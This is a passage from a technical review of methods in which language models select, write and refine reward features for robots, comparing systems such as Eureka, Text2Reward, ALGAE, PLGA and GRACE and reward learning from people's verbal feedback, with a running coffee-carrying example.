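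LGA's most restrictive assumption is that each feature must have a name and an outline in the image. Peng and colleagues note that relative position is hard to express this way, and that the method works on single scenes rather than on features of a whole trajectory. For the coffee robot, LGA could keep the mug and the laptop and hide the stapler. But no mask over the image can select seconds spent over the laptop or maximum tilt, because they are not objects. The policy would have to learn them from the demonstrations, as LGA's designers intend for things like speed. PLGA and ALGAE, two later methods that Peng developed with other colleagues, also use behaviour to find features that the instruction leaves out.

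### Choosing terms for a reward

Language models can also write code, and a reward function is usually a short program. Each term in the program is a reward feature, which can be a tilt or a duration as easily as an object.

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the model a fixed set of terms to work with. Their reward has the form

R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

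Each rᵢ measures the gap between the robot's situation and a target ψᵢ. For example, one rᵢ is the height of the robot's body minus a desired height. The function nᵢ turns that gap into a penalty, which is smallest when the gap is zero, and the weight wᵢ sets how much the penalty counts. Engineers wrote the terms, and GPT-4 chose which to use and set their targets. It first filled in a template describing the motion in English, then turned that description into code. The prompt included an instruction not to invent new functions. A planner then computed the best-scoring motion, fast enough for a person to watch and type corrections.

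Yu and colleagues tried 17 tasks, nine on a simulated four-legged robot and eight on a simulated arm with a five-fingered hand. Their system handled 90% of them reliably, compared with 50% for one in which the model strung together ready-made movements. Without the English description, the model asked to open a drawer often included a reward for the drawer being open but left out one for the hand approaching the handle, even though the term for that was on the list.

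That error differs from forgetting about tilt, because the drawer's owner doesn't care where the hand goes. Approaching the handle only helps the robot find the right behaviour. Reward code mixes terms like this, which guide the search, with terms that describe what the person wants. When a guiding term is missing, the robot visibly fails, but a missing preference may go unnoticed because the robot can spill the coffee and still succeed at the task as written.

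A fixed list of reward functions also limits which instructions can be turned into rewards. For the simulated arm, GPT-4 could call functions that rewarded bringing two objects together, turning or lifting an object, and opening or closing a joint. None rewarded keeping two objects apart, so GPT-4 could not express "not over my laptop" as a reward, even if it interpreted the phrase correctly. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed terms trade flexibility for stability, and they name designing rewards from scratch as the next step.

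### Inventing them instead

Two systems took that step within months. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 an instruction, a description of the environment as Python classes, and helper functions for calculations such as distances and rotations. The model could combine these freely and use different reward terms at different stages of a task. The system ran the resulting reward code and returned any error messages to the model, which cut the share of broken programs from 10% to nearly zero. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, robots trained on the generated rewards did about as well as or better than robots trained on expert-tuned rewards.

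When a model selects features from a list, a person can check its work. VIMA has 110 answers, each right or wrong, and any accepted feature already has a tested measurement. A model that invents features can propose ones that no list contains, but a person then has nothing to check the result against. Someone reading the code can judge the terms it contains but has to think of any missing ones unaided. The model also has to write the measurement for each feature, and it can get that wrong.

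The model is also limited in the features it can invent, because it can only combine variables that the environment exposes. If the simulator tracks the mug and the owner but has no laptop, the model cannot write a laptop term that runs, however much it knows.

Ma and colleagues dropped the hand-written description of the environment and gave GPT-4 the relevant parts of the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed. Their system, Eureka, has GPT-4 write 16 reward programs at a time, trains a robot with each, and keeps the program whose robot does best. GPT-4 then receives that program and a summary of the training, and writes 16 new versions. The process runs for five rounds.

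Sampling several programs matters because the programs a model writes vary so much in quality. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a 2026 review and benchmark of such methods, describes one round of Eureka in which the model wrote eight programs for pressing a button from the same prompt. The robot trained with the best program succeeded 89% of the time, while the one trained with the worst never succeeded.

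### Revising features with training results

Eureka's training summary, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection, lists the value of every reward term at intervals during training. An overall score can show that a reward works badly, and the separate values help identify which term is at fault. If a term's value never changes, the robot can't learn from it, and if one term is much larger than the others, they have little effect. When the team removed these values and reported only the overall score, performance on one set of nine tasks fell by 28.6% on average.

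The paper prints an example in which a robot hand must turn an object to a target orientation. The revised program changes one term's steepness, replaces the formula of another, and adds a third:

| Term | First version | Revised version | Revised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | exp(−20 × error in orientation) | exp(−30 × error in orientation) | 0.5 |
| Fingertips | distance from the object to the nearest fingertip | exp(−10 × the same distance), at most 1 | 0.3 |
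| Spin penalty | none | exp(−5 × (spin − 0.5)) if spin is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | −0.2 |

The first version adds the fingertip distance to the reward, so the hand gets more reward for keeping its fingers away from the object. The revision corrects this, but its new penalty is also flawed. The penalty has a sensible name and a sensible aim, to discourage wild spinning, but its formula does something close to the opposite. It is largest when the object spins just faster than the threshold and shrinks towards zero as the spin increases, so the penalty is about 0.12 at a spin of 0.6 and almost zero at 1.5.

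Anyone who reads the code can find that mistake. This is an advantage over using a large pretrained model to judge a robot's behaviour, because a judge that returns only a score has no line labelled "spin penalty" to inspect. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods, which often judge directly from video. It contrasts these reusable judges with Eureka, Text2Reward and Language to Rewards, which write new code for each task.

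On the main benchmark, Eureka's rewards beat the experts' on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. They also beat a version of Language to Rewards whose list of terms included pieces of the experts' rewards, which suggests that letting the model invent its own terms helped. These results don't show that common sense is enough, because much of the success came from the search for better rewards. Eureka's first attempts did worse on average than the experts' rewards and overtook them only after rounds of training and revision. A few of the final rewards correlated negatively with the experts' and still trained better robots.

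Eureka's search needs a fitness function, a score for the finished behaviour that someone has supplied beforehand, such as whether the hand reached the right orientation. The training results can therefore show only which features help to raise that score. If the coffee robot's fitness is the share of mugs it delivers, a tilt term that slows it down will look like a mistake, and the next round may well remove it, even though the model's common sense put it there.

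Ma and colleagues recognise that the fitness function may not match what people want. In a separate trial, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and typed comments in place of the automatic summary. The resulting runner was a little slower than the one from the automatic search, but a large majority of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred it. Its gait was steadier and safer, qualities the speed score had not rewarded.

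Xie and colleagues also have a person watch the robot and comment. They note that a user who asks a robot to open a cabinet may not think to say that it should pull the handle rather than the edge of the door. In one of their trials, a four-legged robot told to lie down did so the wrong way up, and a one-sentence correction fixed it. The model had not supplied the missing detail from common sense, though one might have expected it to, and a person had to see the result to notice the problem.

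### Keeping the parts that work

Eureka rewrites the whole program each time, so a good term can disappear along with a bad one. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the terms separate. Its reward is again a weighted sum of features, which it calls modules. Each module has a name, a list of inputs, a description in English and a piece of code, and it stays in a shared pool from one round to the next. The model can add a module, delete one, modify its code, or rewrite both the code and the description. Modifying only the code can fix a module that measures the right thing incorrectly, while rewriting both can replace one that measures the wrong thing. If every new version of the pool performs clearly worse than the best so far, the system returns to the old pool and tells the model what failed.

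The model proposes some of the weights, and the system calculates the rest by comparing each module's values during training with the robot's performance, allowing for a delay. A module whose values rise with performance gets more weight. The system also occasionally tries little-used modules.

Across 17 tasks, MLREF had the highest average score, 25.2% above the best rival in one group of tasks and 6.6% above it in the other, though in the second group it came first on only two of ten tasks. Liu and colleagues also tested removing or replacing parts of the system on three tasks. Performance fell to 73% of the full version's without the pool, and to 53% without the model's written analysis of the task and of earlier rounds. It fell furthest, to 41%, when they replaced the language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the older GPT-4o. On a task with a bottle cap, success fell from 99% to 4%. Models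 evidently differ a good deal in their "common sense", at least when they have to put it into working code.

Crediting modules by their correlation with performance can reduce the weight of a module that prevents damage. Suppose the coffee robot learns to move faster during training. It delivers more mugs but also tips them further, so performance improves while the tilt penalty gets worse. Because that correlation is negative, the tilt penalty gets less weight, even though it is the only module that protects the desk.

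### A comparison of the methods

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) expresses 14 methods of this kind as configurations of a single loop (write rewards, check them, train, evaluate, select). It compares six of them, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards and most methods training 40 policies per search. REvolve, which keeps a varied population of rewards instead of a single winner, did best overall, and the other five were hard to tell apart. Of 30 design choices the researchers tested separately, only four clearly helped, and these were simple ones such as summarising the feedback.

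The gains shrank with each round. The researchers attribute this to later rounds mainly adjusting coefficients, since most of the reward programs are weighted sums. They also measured how far each reward was from the benchmark's own reward, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. Between the first and last rounds, this distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and it rose in ten. So the loop improves the robot's performance, but generally without bringing the reward closer to the human-designed one. If later rounds mostly tune coefficients, the final reward largely uses the features the model chose at the start.

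Policies that scored highly sometimes behaved strangely. Two of the researchers watched videos of simulated humanoids that had learned to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural; some of them flailed their way forward. The study was small, and both raters came from the project, but the researchers also wrote simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked on the spot and scored about as well. That result doesn't depend on the raters' judgement. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* points out that a task description usually states what to achieve and leaves out much of how to achieve it.

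In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Any carer would know that force matters here, and a language model would very likely list it if asked, but the reward did not penalize it enough to prevent a good score.

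## The view that behaviour must fill in what the instruction leaves out

A language model can guess that most people dislike spilt coffee, but it is much less likely to guess that one particular owner wants nothing carried over a certain notebook, and the owner may not think to mention it. On this view, the robot should look for such preferences in what people do. If the owner says only "bring my coffee" but steers the arm round the notebook in every demonstration, the detour is evidence that something there matters, though it doesn't show what. The owner may be protecting the notebook, or may dislike having an arm pass so close to their elbow. A language model can name these possibilities and rank them.

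Each object on a desk may or may not matter to its owner, so ten objects allow 1,024 combinations, and an instruction that mentions one object still leaves 512. Demonstrations rule out many of these, but they still fit a large number of numerical patterns, most of them meaningless. The model must pick one that a person could plausibly care about.

### Two demonstrations that ought to match

Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, applied this idea to LGA, which hides every part of a scene that a language model classifies as irrelevant to the instruction. Suppose the instruction is "throw away the can". In one demonstration, a person guides the robot straight across a shirt on the floor. In another, the person guides it round a drill on the floor. LGA keeps the can and the bin but hides the shirt and the drill. The two scenes then look the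 same, and the instruction doesn't account for the difference in the person's behaviour.

Their method, PLGA, searches the demonstrations for such pairs. For trajectories τ and τ′, which start from scenes s and s′ under the same instruction ℓ, it checks whether

‖τ − τ′‖² > κ and f̂(s, ℓ) = f̂(s′, ℓ)

The first condition requires the motions to differ by more than a threshold κ, set at about 0.2. The second requires LGA's abstraction f̂ to give the same result for both scenes.

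When a pair meets both conditions, PLGA gives GPT-4 a list of what the scenes have in common and a list of what only one of them contains. The prompt explains that the user took different trajectories in the two scenes, and asks for the likeliest preferences behind the difference, each with a confidence score. The scores pᵢ must add up to 1, and PLGA computes their entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is low when one answer scores much higher than the rest. With natural logarithms, scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.64, while four equal scores give 1.39. Peng and colleagues set the threshold at 1.0. PLGA accepts the top answer, such as "avoid electronics", if the entropy is below the threshold, but the robot asks the person to describe the preference in their own words if it is above.

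Either way, GPT-4 then selects features again, with the preference added to the instruction. The selected features can therefore include laptops even if the robot has only seen a person avoid a drill. Finally, PLGA trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, as LGA does.

The prompt leaves out how the behaviour changed. A person who walks round the drill and a person who goes over to pick it up produce the same text, so the model can infer avoidance only from common sense. Peng and colleagues acknowledge discarding this information. The entropy test is also limited, since it measures only how evenly the model spreads its confidence over its own answers. If GPT-4 assigns 90% confidence to electronics, the robot doesn't ask, even if the person avoided the drill only because it was borrowed.

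### PLGA's tests

The simulated experiments used nine tabletop tasks, each with a preference that the instruction did not mention. For example, the instruction was to pick up a tomato when the user wanted a ripe one, or to sweep food into a sink when the user wanted it kept away from hot objects. A program supplied 20 demonstrations per task, ten with the relevant feature in the scene and ten without. PLGA tended to succeed more often than LGA and ordinary instruction-following imitation, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four tasks. Each policy was tested in only five scenes, and some results varied widely.

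These demonstrations also made the hidden preference unusually easy to find, because half of them showed the behaviour with the feature and half without it. Someone teaching a robot at home would produce that contrast only by chance.

To test asking users questions, the team used tasks that depended on personal preferences, such as a favourite food or a kind of object to avoid. GPT-4's answers had significantly higher entropy on these tasks than on the earlier ones, and the team used that comparison to choose the threshold of 1.0. In a study, twelve people described their preferences in words in one condition and corrected LGA's list of features in the other. They found describing a preference less demanding, less rushed and much less frustrating than correcting the list, and rated their own performance about the same in both conditions.

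Policies trained with the participants' descriptions did significantly better than those from LGA without human help. The study used lists that the same participants had corrected as the ground truth. Every participant was asked for a preference in every scenario, so the study shows that the answers are useful but not that the robot would ask at the right moments.

The last trials used Spot, the four-legged robot. After demonstrations that crossed a shirt and avoided a drill, it crossed a pair of trousers and avoided a laptop, which it had not seen in training. Peng and colleagues report that it completed its tasks consistently, though they give no success rate, and they attribute most failures to wrong or missing captions. The result fits "avoid electronics", but drills and laptops are also hard and breakable, while shirts and trousers are neither, so a robot that had learned to avoid hard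 objects or breakable ones would have passed the same test.

### Comparing a demonstration with the robot's best attempt

PLGA needs two demonstrations that differ. ALGAE can work from one, because the robot supplies the other trajectory, and it learns a reward function instead of copying actions. Peng and colleagues designed it as a loop:

1. Fit weights for the current features to the demonstration, using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.
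2. Compute the trajectory that scores highest under the fitted reward.
3. Show a language model this trajectory and the demonstration, and ask for the one feature that best explains what the demonstration did better.
4. Ask the model for code that measures this feature, and add it to the list.
5. Refit the weights and compute the best trajectory again. Stop if it is close enough to the demonstration, and otherwise return to step 3.

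The aim is to find the features φ and weights w that together best explain the demonstration τ. ALGAE holds one fixed while it improves the other:

φᵏ⁺¹ = argmax over φ of p(φ | wᵏ, τ)

wᵏ⁺¹ = argmax over w of p(τ | φᵏ⁺¹, w)

The second line fits the weights in the usual way. Nobody has a formula for the probability in the first line, so the language model's suggestion substitutes for it.

The comparison is informative because the fitting has already used the listed features as well as it can, so any remaining difference between the robot's motion and the person's probably lies in something the list doesn't measure. In the mug example, suppose the list contains only length and laptop time, and the owner demonstrates B, the long way round with the mug level. Motion D follows the same route with the mug tipped, so it scores the same as B and the robot may choose it. B and D differ only in tilt,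 so the missing feature is about as easy to spot as it could be. But if the robot happens to choose B, its trajectory matches the owner's and the model has no difference to explain, even though tilt is still missing from the list.

In the experiments with a simulated arm, the model had to find the difference between two long tables of raw numbers. The prompt helped by describing the cup as fragile and at risk of slipping, and by suggesting that the model think about how the robot's position and orientation affect the task of bringing coffee. Besides the table, the only objects it listed were a laptop and a person. The four features that the experiments removed were the distances from the laptop and the person, the height above the table and the orientation of the cup, so the prompt came close to listing the possible answers.

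### Changed goals and moved objects

A reward that relies on a spurious correlation should fail when the scene changes, so Peng and colleagues tested the learned rewards with new goal positions and, separately, with the relevant object moved. They scored each resulting trajectory from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). One baseline learned a reward directly from the full state. Another had the language model list every relevant feature from the description of the task and scene, without a demonstration. In each cell of the arm results below, the first number is for changed goals and the second is for moved objects.

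| Missing feature | ALGAE | Features from description alone | Full state | Random trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.37 / 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.45 | 0.37 / 0.31 | 0.39 / 0.34 |
| Cup orientation | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.36 / 0.36 |
| Distance from person | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.50 | 0.39 / 0.44 | 0.38 / 0.38 |

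On the arm, learning from the full state was about as good as choosing a trajectory at random. Features from the description alone did clearly better, and ALGAE's features did better still. In three small grid mazes, ALGAE scored at least 0.99 every time, while features from the description alone scored between 0.77 and 0.90.

ALGAE has a large lead on the laptop feature, but its lead on the person feature is doubtful. In another baseline, the language model chose the weights as well as the features. On the person feature, that baseline scored 0.67 to ALGAE's 0.66 when the goals changed, and both scored 0.53 when the person moved. The paper's claim that ALGAE outperforms the comparisons on every feature is therefore slightly too strong.

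Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2024), in *ELEMENTAL*, object that ALGAE's tests supplied all but one or two of the true features in advance. This is a fair point, since finding one or two missing features is easier than finding them all. They also describe the tasks as shorter than five steps, but the arm's trajectories had 21 states. When the experiments removed two features, ALGAE's score rose from one round to the next as it found them.

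Peng and colleagues also tried ALGAE on a Spot robot, with three demonstrations for each of three tasks. In one, the robot had to carry a wet rag without dripping on a textbook. ALGAE's advantage over the reward written entirely by the language model was larger on Spot than in simulation, because that reward included the robot's position relative to everything in the cluttered room. The team restricted the robot to poses in safe zones, which also limited how badly it could perform with a wrong reward.

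### Knowing when to stop

Step 5 has to decide whether two trajectories are close enough. In simulation, ALGAE stops when

‖φ*(τ_demonstration) − φ*(τ_robot)‖ < ε

where φ* is the list of true features and ε is a small threshold. A deployed robot doesn't have φ*, and if it did, it would not need ALGAE. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a person should ideally judge whether the robot's behaviour is right. The published scores therefore come from a system that always knew when something was still missing, though not what it was.

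The robot can't measure the distance in the features it has found so far, because B and D are identical in those features if tilt isn't one of them. If it measured the distance in raw positions instead, the loop would keep adding features to explain differences that nobody cares about, since a person and a robot may do a task equally well along slightly different paths.

Unneeded features hurt performance in practice. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* tested a version of ALGAE that received people's verbal corrections as well as demonstrations. This version scored a perfect 1.00 in a navigation task where adding one feature was enough, but 0.59 where an existing feature had to become more general. Over five corrections to a robot arm, its performance fell as spurious features accumulated, because ALGAE can add features but not remove them.

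In Chen and colleagues' system, ELEMENTAL, a model that accepts text and images drafts the features, which replace the true ones. The system then fits the weights to demonstrations. It totals each feature over the robot's behaviour and over the demonstrations, and returns both sets of totals to the model, which revises the features. Without this step, performance dropped on all nine simulated tasks. The full system beat Eureka on eight of them. In the first round, about 80% of its feature code ran without errors, compared with under half of Eureka's complete reward programs, which supports learning the weights from demonstrations.

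However, this comparison cannot detect a feature that the model never drafted. Without a tilt feature, there is no tilt total to compare, so the other totals can agree even when the mug tips. Only the pictures of the demonstration, which the model receives before drafting, could lead it to include tilt.

The robot could instead use the method of Bobu and colleagues, which estimates how well any weights can explain a person's behaviour. The estimate is a number β that multiplies the reward, and a β near zero suggests that the list lacks a feature. Bobu and colleagues warn that this check fails when the known features happen to explain the behaviour fairly well. It fails for motion B, which ties with D for first place when tilt is left out, so the owner looks perfectly rational and β comes out high.

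More demonstrations can help if someone has proposed tilt as a candidate. A reward that ranks B and D equally gives B a probability of at most one half, so it gives ten demonstrations of B in a row a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. A reward with a strong penalty on tilt can make the same ten demonstrations almost certain.

### Reward code from trajectories alone

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, push the reliance on behaviour further. Their system starts from a set of expert trajectories and a set of random ones, and a language model writes reward programs that should score expert states higher. It needs no description of the task, though in some experiments each trajectory came with a short goal in words. The system rates each program r by

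f(r) = E_expert[log D_r(s)] + E_other[log(1 − D_r(s))]

where D_r(s) is the probability, calculated from r, that state s came from an expert. The system then shows the model a program along with states that it scored badly, asks for a better version, and keeps the best programs for the next round. It can also train an agent on the winning program and add the agent's trajectories to the non-expert set. As in ALGAE, the robot's own attempts then become the contrast.

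GRACE needed eight expert trajectories per task in BabyAI, the grid world that ELLA used. The comparison method, GAIL, which trains a neural network to tell expert behaviour from the learner's, received 2,000. Agents trained on GRACE's rewards went to the red ball in every test, compared with 35% of tests for GAIL. In one of the much harder levels, the agent had to open the door that matched a key, and GRACE's reward led to 35% success, compared with 79% for the true reward. GRACE did well on three of four simulated walking and hopping robots but fell behind GAIL on the humanoid, perhaps because the language model handled such long lists of numbers poorly.

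Sapora and colleagues present the code as interpretable, and for BabyAI it largely is, with functions that find the agent and the target object. Their reward for a one-legged hopping robot is harder to interpret. Its inputs are numbered rather than named, and its terms reflect statistical differences between expert states and the learner's. One comment describes a bonus for a negative first input, but the code subtracts reward in that case. Another term subtracts reward when the input is positive, so together the two terms penalise any distance from zero. The search kept this program because it separated the expert's states from the learner's, which is much weaker evidence about what anyone cares about than a feature with a name and a reason.

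GRACE's failures also depended on the trajectories it had for comparison. In a task with two doors, it often wrote a reward that ignored the order in which the agent should open them. In a task that required moving two balls to particular rooms, the reward sometimes counted picking up and dropping both balls but ignored where they landed. Sapora and colleagues note that a suitable negative example easily fixes such errors. But a randomly moving agent will rarely open both doors in the wrong order, so the initial examples are unlikely to include that mistake.

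Most of these systems assume that the robot already provides suitable variables for the reward code. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) relaxes this assumption by computing the motion in camera images. A language model revises the structure of the reward program, and a numerical optimiser fits the program's parameters to a few demonstrations. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out that reward code can still be precise yet misaligned if the available variables miss something important.

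### Preferences that leave no trace

Suppose the laptop stood at the far edge of the desk, beyond the arm's reach, during every demonstration. The owner still cares about it, but nothing in the recordings depends on it. If laptop time is zero in the demonstrations and in every alternative the robot considers, the demonstrated and predicted averages are always equal, so the maximum-entropy update never changes the weight on laptop time. ALGAE can't help, because neither the person's trajectory nor the robot's comes near the laptop, so there is no difference to explain. In ALGAE's tests with moved objects, the laptop had affected the demonstrations before anyone moved it.

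A feature that stays constant only in the demonstrations is easier to recover. If the owner always keeps the mug level, no two demonstrations differ in tilt, so PLGA learns nothing about tilt. ALGAE gets a contrast as soon as the robot tips the mug. It only needs the feature to vary between the person's behaviour and the alternatives, so a good set of alternatives can make up for rather uniform demonstrations.

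Variation is ambiguous too. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may be indifferent to the laptop or may have been too busy to attend to it. They give each feature its own attention factor βᵢ:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Only the product βᵢwᵢ affects behaviour. It is zero if the person doesn't care about the feature, and also if they care but paid it no attention, so no number of such demonstrations can distinguish the two cases. To judge whether a feature varies more than it should, Merker and colleagues simulate demonstrators who attend to it and others who ignore it. A steady distance from the laptop suggests that the person cares about that distance only if demonstrators who ignored it would have varied it.

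Even a visible contrast can be hard to interpret. In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people learned in advance that four things mattered: keeping the mug upright, staying near the table, and staying away from electronics and from people. In one condition, they watched the robot carry out its current best trajectory and then gave demonstrations to correct it, but they often misidentified which feature the robot had failed to learn. ALGAE gives a language model a similar task without providing the four possible answers.

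When behaviour fits several explanations, the choice between them depends on the language model's common sense. If the owner always sits behind the laptop, a detour could protect either of them, and a model will probably name the laptop. Peng and colleagues accept that ALGAE works only where the model's expectations match what the person wants. If the person has an unusual preference, the demonstrations must therefore rule out the usual explanation, for example by including one with the owner's chair moved. Merker and colleagues have the robot ask for demonstrations about a feature it is unsure of, but it can ask only about features already on its list.

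## The view that people's feedback in words should set the weights

On this view, a robot should act first, let the person watch, and learn its feature weights from what the person says about the result. An owner who would never think to mention tilt in advance will mention it after the robot spills coffee on the desk. Such a remark takes less effort than a demonstration, and it can convey more than a choice between two motions, which shows only which one the person prefers.

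This is difficult because people comment in many ways. "Good job", "you should have gone round" and "I don't like the mug over my laptop" all give information about the reward, but only the last names a feature. Earlier systems generally used one kind of feedback, such as a rating or a command. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let people type whatever they liked.

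### Turning a remark into a number and a target

Their method converts each message into a number ζ for its sentiment, meaning how positive or negative it is, and a list f of the features it concerns. They measured sentiment with an existing program designed for social media posts, which rates wording from −1 to 1, and multiplied the rating by 30. "Keep it up excellent" scored +17, and "I think Yellow is bad" scored −16.

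To find f, the system needs to know what kind of feedback it has received. A classifier, trained on 685 messages that the researchers had labelled, sorts messages into three kinds:

| Kind | Example | Features that the sentiment applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Good job" | Those of the trajectory the learner has just produced |
| Imperative | "You should have gone to the living room" | Those of the behaviour that the message recommends |
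| Descriptive | "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" | Those that the message names |

Sumers and colleagues then treat the sentiment as a noisy measurement of the reward that those features carry:

ζ = f·w + noise, where the noise has variance σ²

This makes learning the weights a case of Bayesian linear regression. The learner starts with a best guess μ for the weights and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how uncertain each weight is and how errors in different weights go together. After each message, it updates its guess:

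μ ← μ + Σf (ζ − f·μ) / (f·Σf + σ²)

The term ζ − f·μ is the difference between the sentiment the learner received and the one it expected. The rest of the formula divides this difference among the features in f and changes uncertain weights more than well-established ones. Each message also reduces the uncertainty in Σ. This method looks for weights that explain a person's opinion of the robot's behaviour, rather than the person's own actions as in inverse reinforcement learning.

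### Two remarks about a mug

Suppose every weight starts at 0 with variance 25, and the noise variance is also 25. The owner says, "I don't like the mug over my laptop", and the sentiment is −16. The message names one feature, so f is 1 for the laptop and 0 for everything else. The new laptop weight is

0 + 25 × (−16 − 0) / (25 + 25) = −8

The weight moves halfway to −16 because the learner trusts the message and its starting guess equally.

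Now start again, and suppose that the owner says only "Not good", with a sentiment of −10, after a motion with one unit of laptop time and one of tilt. The remark is evaluative, so f is 1 for both features, and each weight becomes

0 + 25 × (−10 − 0) / (25 + 25 + 25) ≈ −3.3

The learner has lowered both weights equally because it has no evidence for treating them differently. If one is really lower than −3.3, the other is probably higher. "Not good" gives information about the sum of the weights but not their difference, so repeating it after similar motions would never determine each weight separately.

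If the owner now adds a more specific remark, "I don't like the mug over my laptop", the laptop weight falls to −8.4 and the tilt weight rises from −3.3 to −0.8, although the owner did not mention tilt. The tilt weight changes because the laptop now accounts for most of the earlier complaint. If the owner disliked the tilt too, this change is a mistake, and the owner will have to make another remark to correct it.

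The noise variance of 25 is only for illustration. Sumers and colleagues used ½, which would move the laptop weight to −15.7 after the first remark. With that setting, the learner treats each remark as almost exact. This suits a game in which the teacher knows the exact rules, but it is risky with an owner who exaggerates.

### Three learners and their teachers

To see how people give feedback without restrictions, Sumers and colleagues recruited 104 pairs, each with a teacher and a learner, to play ten levels of a game. In each level, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot towards some of 20 objects, without seeing how many points each was worth. An object's colour determined whether it added or subtracted points, and its shape determined how many. The teacher, who could see the values, then typed as much feedback as they liked.

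Evaluative feedback, which does not separate the weights of different features, was the most common kind and appeared in 63% of the rounds. Descriptive feedback appeared in 34% and imperative feedback in 6%, and some rounds contained more than one kind. Teachers tended to describe the valuable shapes at first and switch to praise as the learner improved.

The team built three artificial learners. The literal learner follows the rules above. The pragmatic learner also assumes that a message without clear sentiment, such as "pink circles", is positive, and that features the teacher leaves out are not worth pursuing, which is an assumption about the meaning of silence. The third is a neural network that learned from the recorded games to predict the weights directly from a message and the behaviour before it. The team tested all three on messages from the original games, then recruited 148 more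 people to teach them live. The scores are average percentages of the highest possible score:

| Learner | Recorded messages | Live teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Human | – | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner did significantly better than the literal one and came close to the human learners, who had the advantage of also seeing their score after each level. Learners improved faster over the ten levels with live teachers, who could respond to the mistakes they saw. In a separate test with messages from many teachers, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 from descriptive feedback alone, 50.4 from evaluative and 31.7 from imperative.

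Grounding was easy in the game because teachers used a small set of words for colours, shapes and corners of the screen, which simple text matching could find. Most of the useful feedback was also about what to collect. The neural network handled negative descriptions badly because they were rare in its training data, but the owner of a coffee-carrying robot would probably give many of them, such as "I don't like the mug over my laptop".

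Sentiment is also a rough guide to how much something matters. A polite owner may use milder words for a ruined laptop than a cheerful owner uses for a good cup of coffee. "Too close to my laptop" contains no obviously negative word, so a program that scores wording may well rate it neutral, and the pragmatic learner would then treat it as praise.

### What a choice of words reveals

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that infers what a person values from why they chose certain words over others, rather than from the tone of the remark. Suppose a traveller says, "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight is the most expensive one available. A system that first identifies the flight and then infers a reward from that choice may conclude that the traveller likes high fares. But the traveller could have asked for "the expensive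 flight", so naming the airline instead suggests that they care about the airline rather than the high fare.

Their model gives the probability that a person with weights w will say u when the available flights are M:

P(u | w, M) = α P_action(u | w, M) + (1 − α) P_reward(u | w)

P_action models words chosen to pick out the best flight in this list, while P_reward models words chosen to describe the person's tastes in general. The number α sets the balance between the two, and Lin and colleagues used 0.5. The learner then applies Bayes' rule to find which weights would have made the remark likely.

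They collected 2,568 remarks from 813 games in which one person had to get another to book the right flights. The game assigned each traveller weights on eight features, such as airline, price and number of stops. Some travellers tried to list all their preferences, while others typed something like "i like the flight that is $64". The test was how often the learned weights picked the best of three flights in lists the system had not seen, where guessing would be right a third of the time:

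| What the learner used | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Only the flight that the words picked out | 52.8% |
| Only the words as a description of tastes | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
| Three of the eight weights, known exactly | 60.2% |

Most of the information evidently came from what the words described, since including the choice of flight added only 1.3 percentage points. The researchers also tested on the 91 games in which the players had communicated best, so the figures for ordinary conversations would probably be lower.

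Descriptions helped most at the start of a game, but people kept mentioning the same few striking features, while each new choice of flight gave some information about all eight. Similarly, an owner who says "not over my laptop" ten times has said little about tilt, although ten choices between motions might reveal a good deal about it.

### "Move farther from the stove"

Many remarks ask for a change in some direction without saying how large it should be. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, learn from these remarks without a list of named features. One neural network turns a trajectory into a list of numbers φ, and a language model turns a sentence into a list ψ of the same length. The training data consist of pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how B differs from A. Training adjusts both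 networks to raise

P(sentence | A, B) = sigmoid(ψ·(φ_B − φ_A))

where the sigmoid function converts any number into a probability. After training, "move farther from the stove" corresponds to a direction among the numbers that represent trajectories. Adding ψ to the φ of the robot's latest motion gives the numbers for an imaginary motion that passes farther from the stove. The system then trains a reward function with the Bradley–Terry model, as if the person had compared the two motions and chosen the imaginary one.

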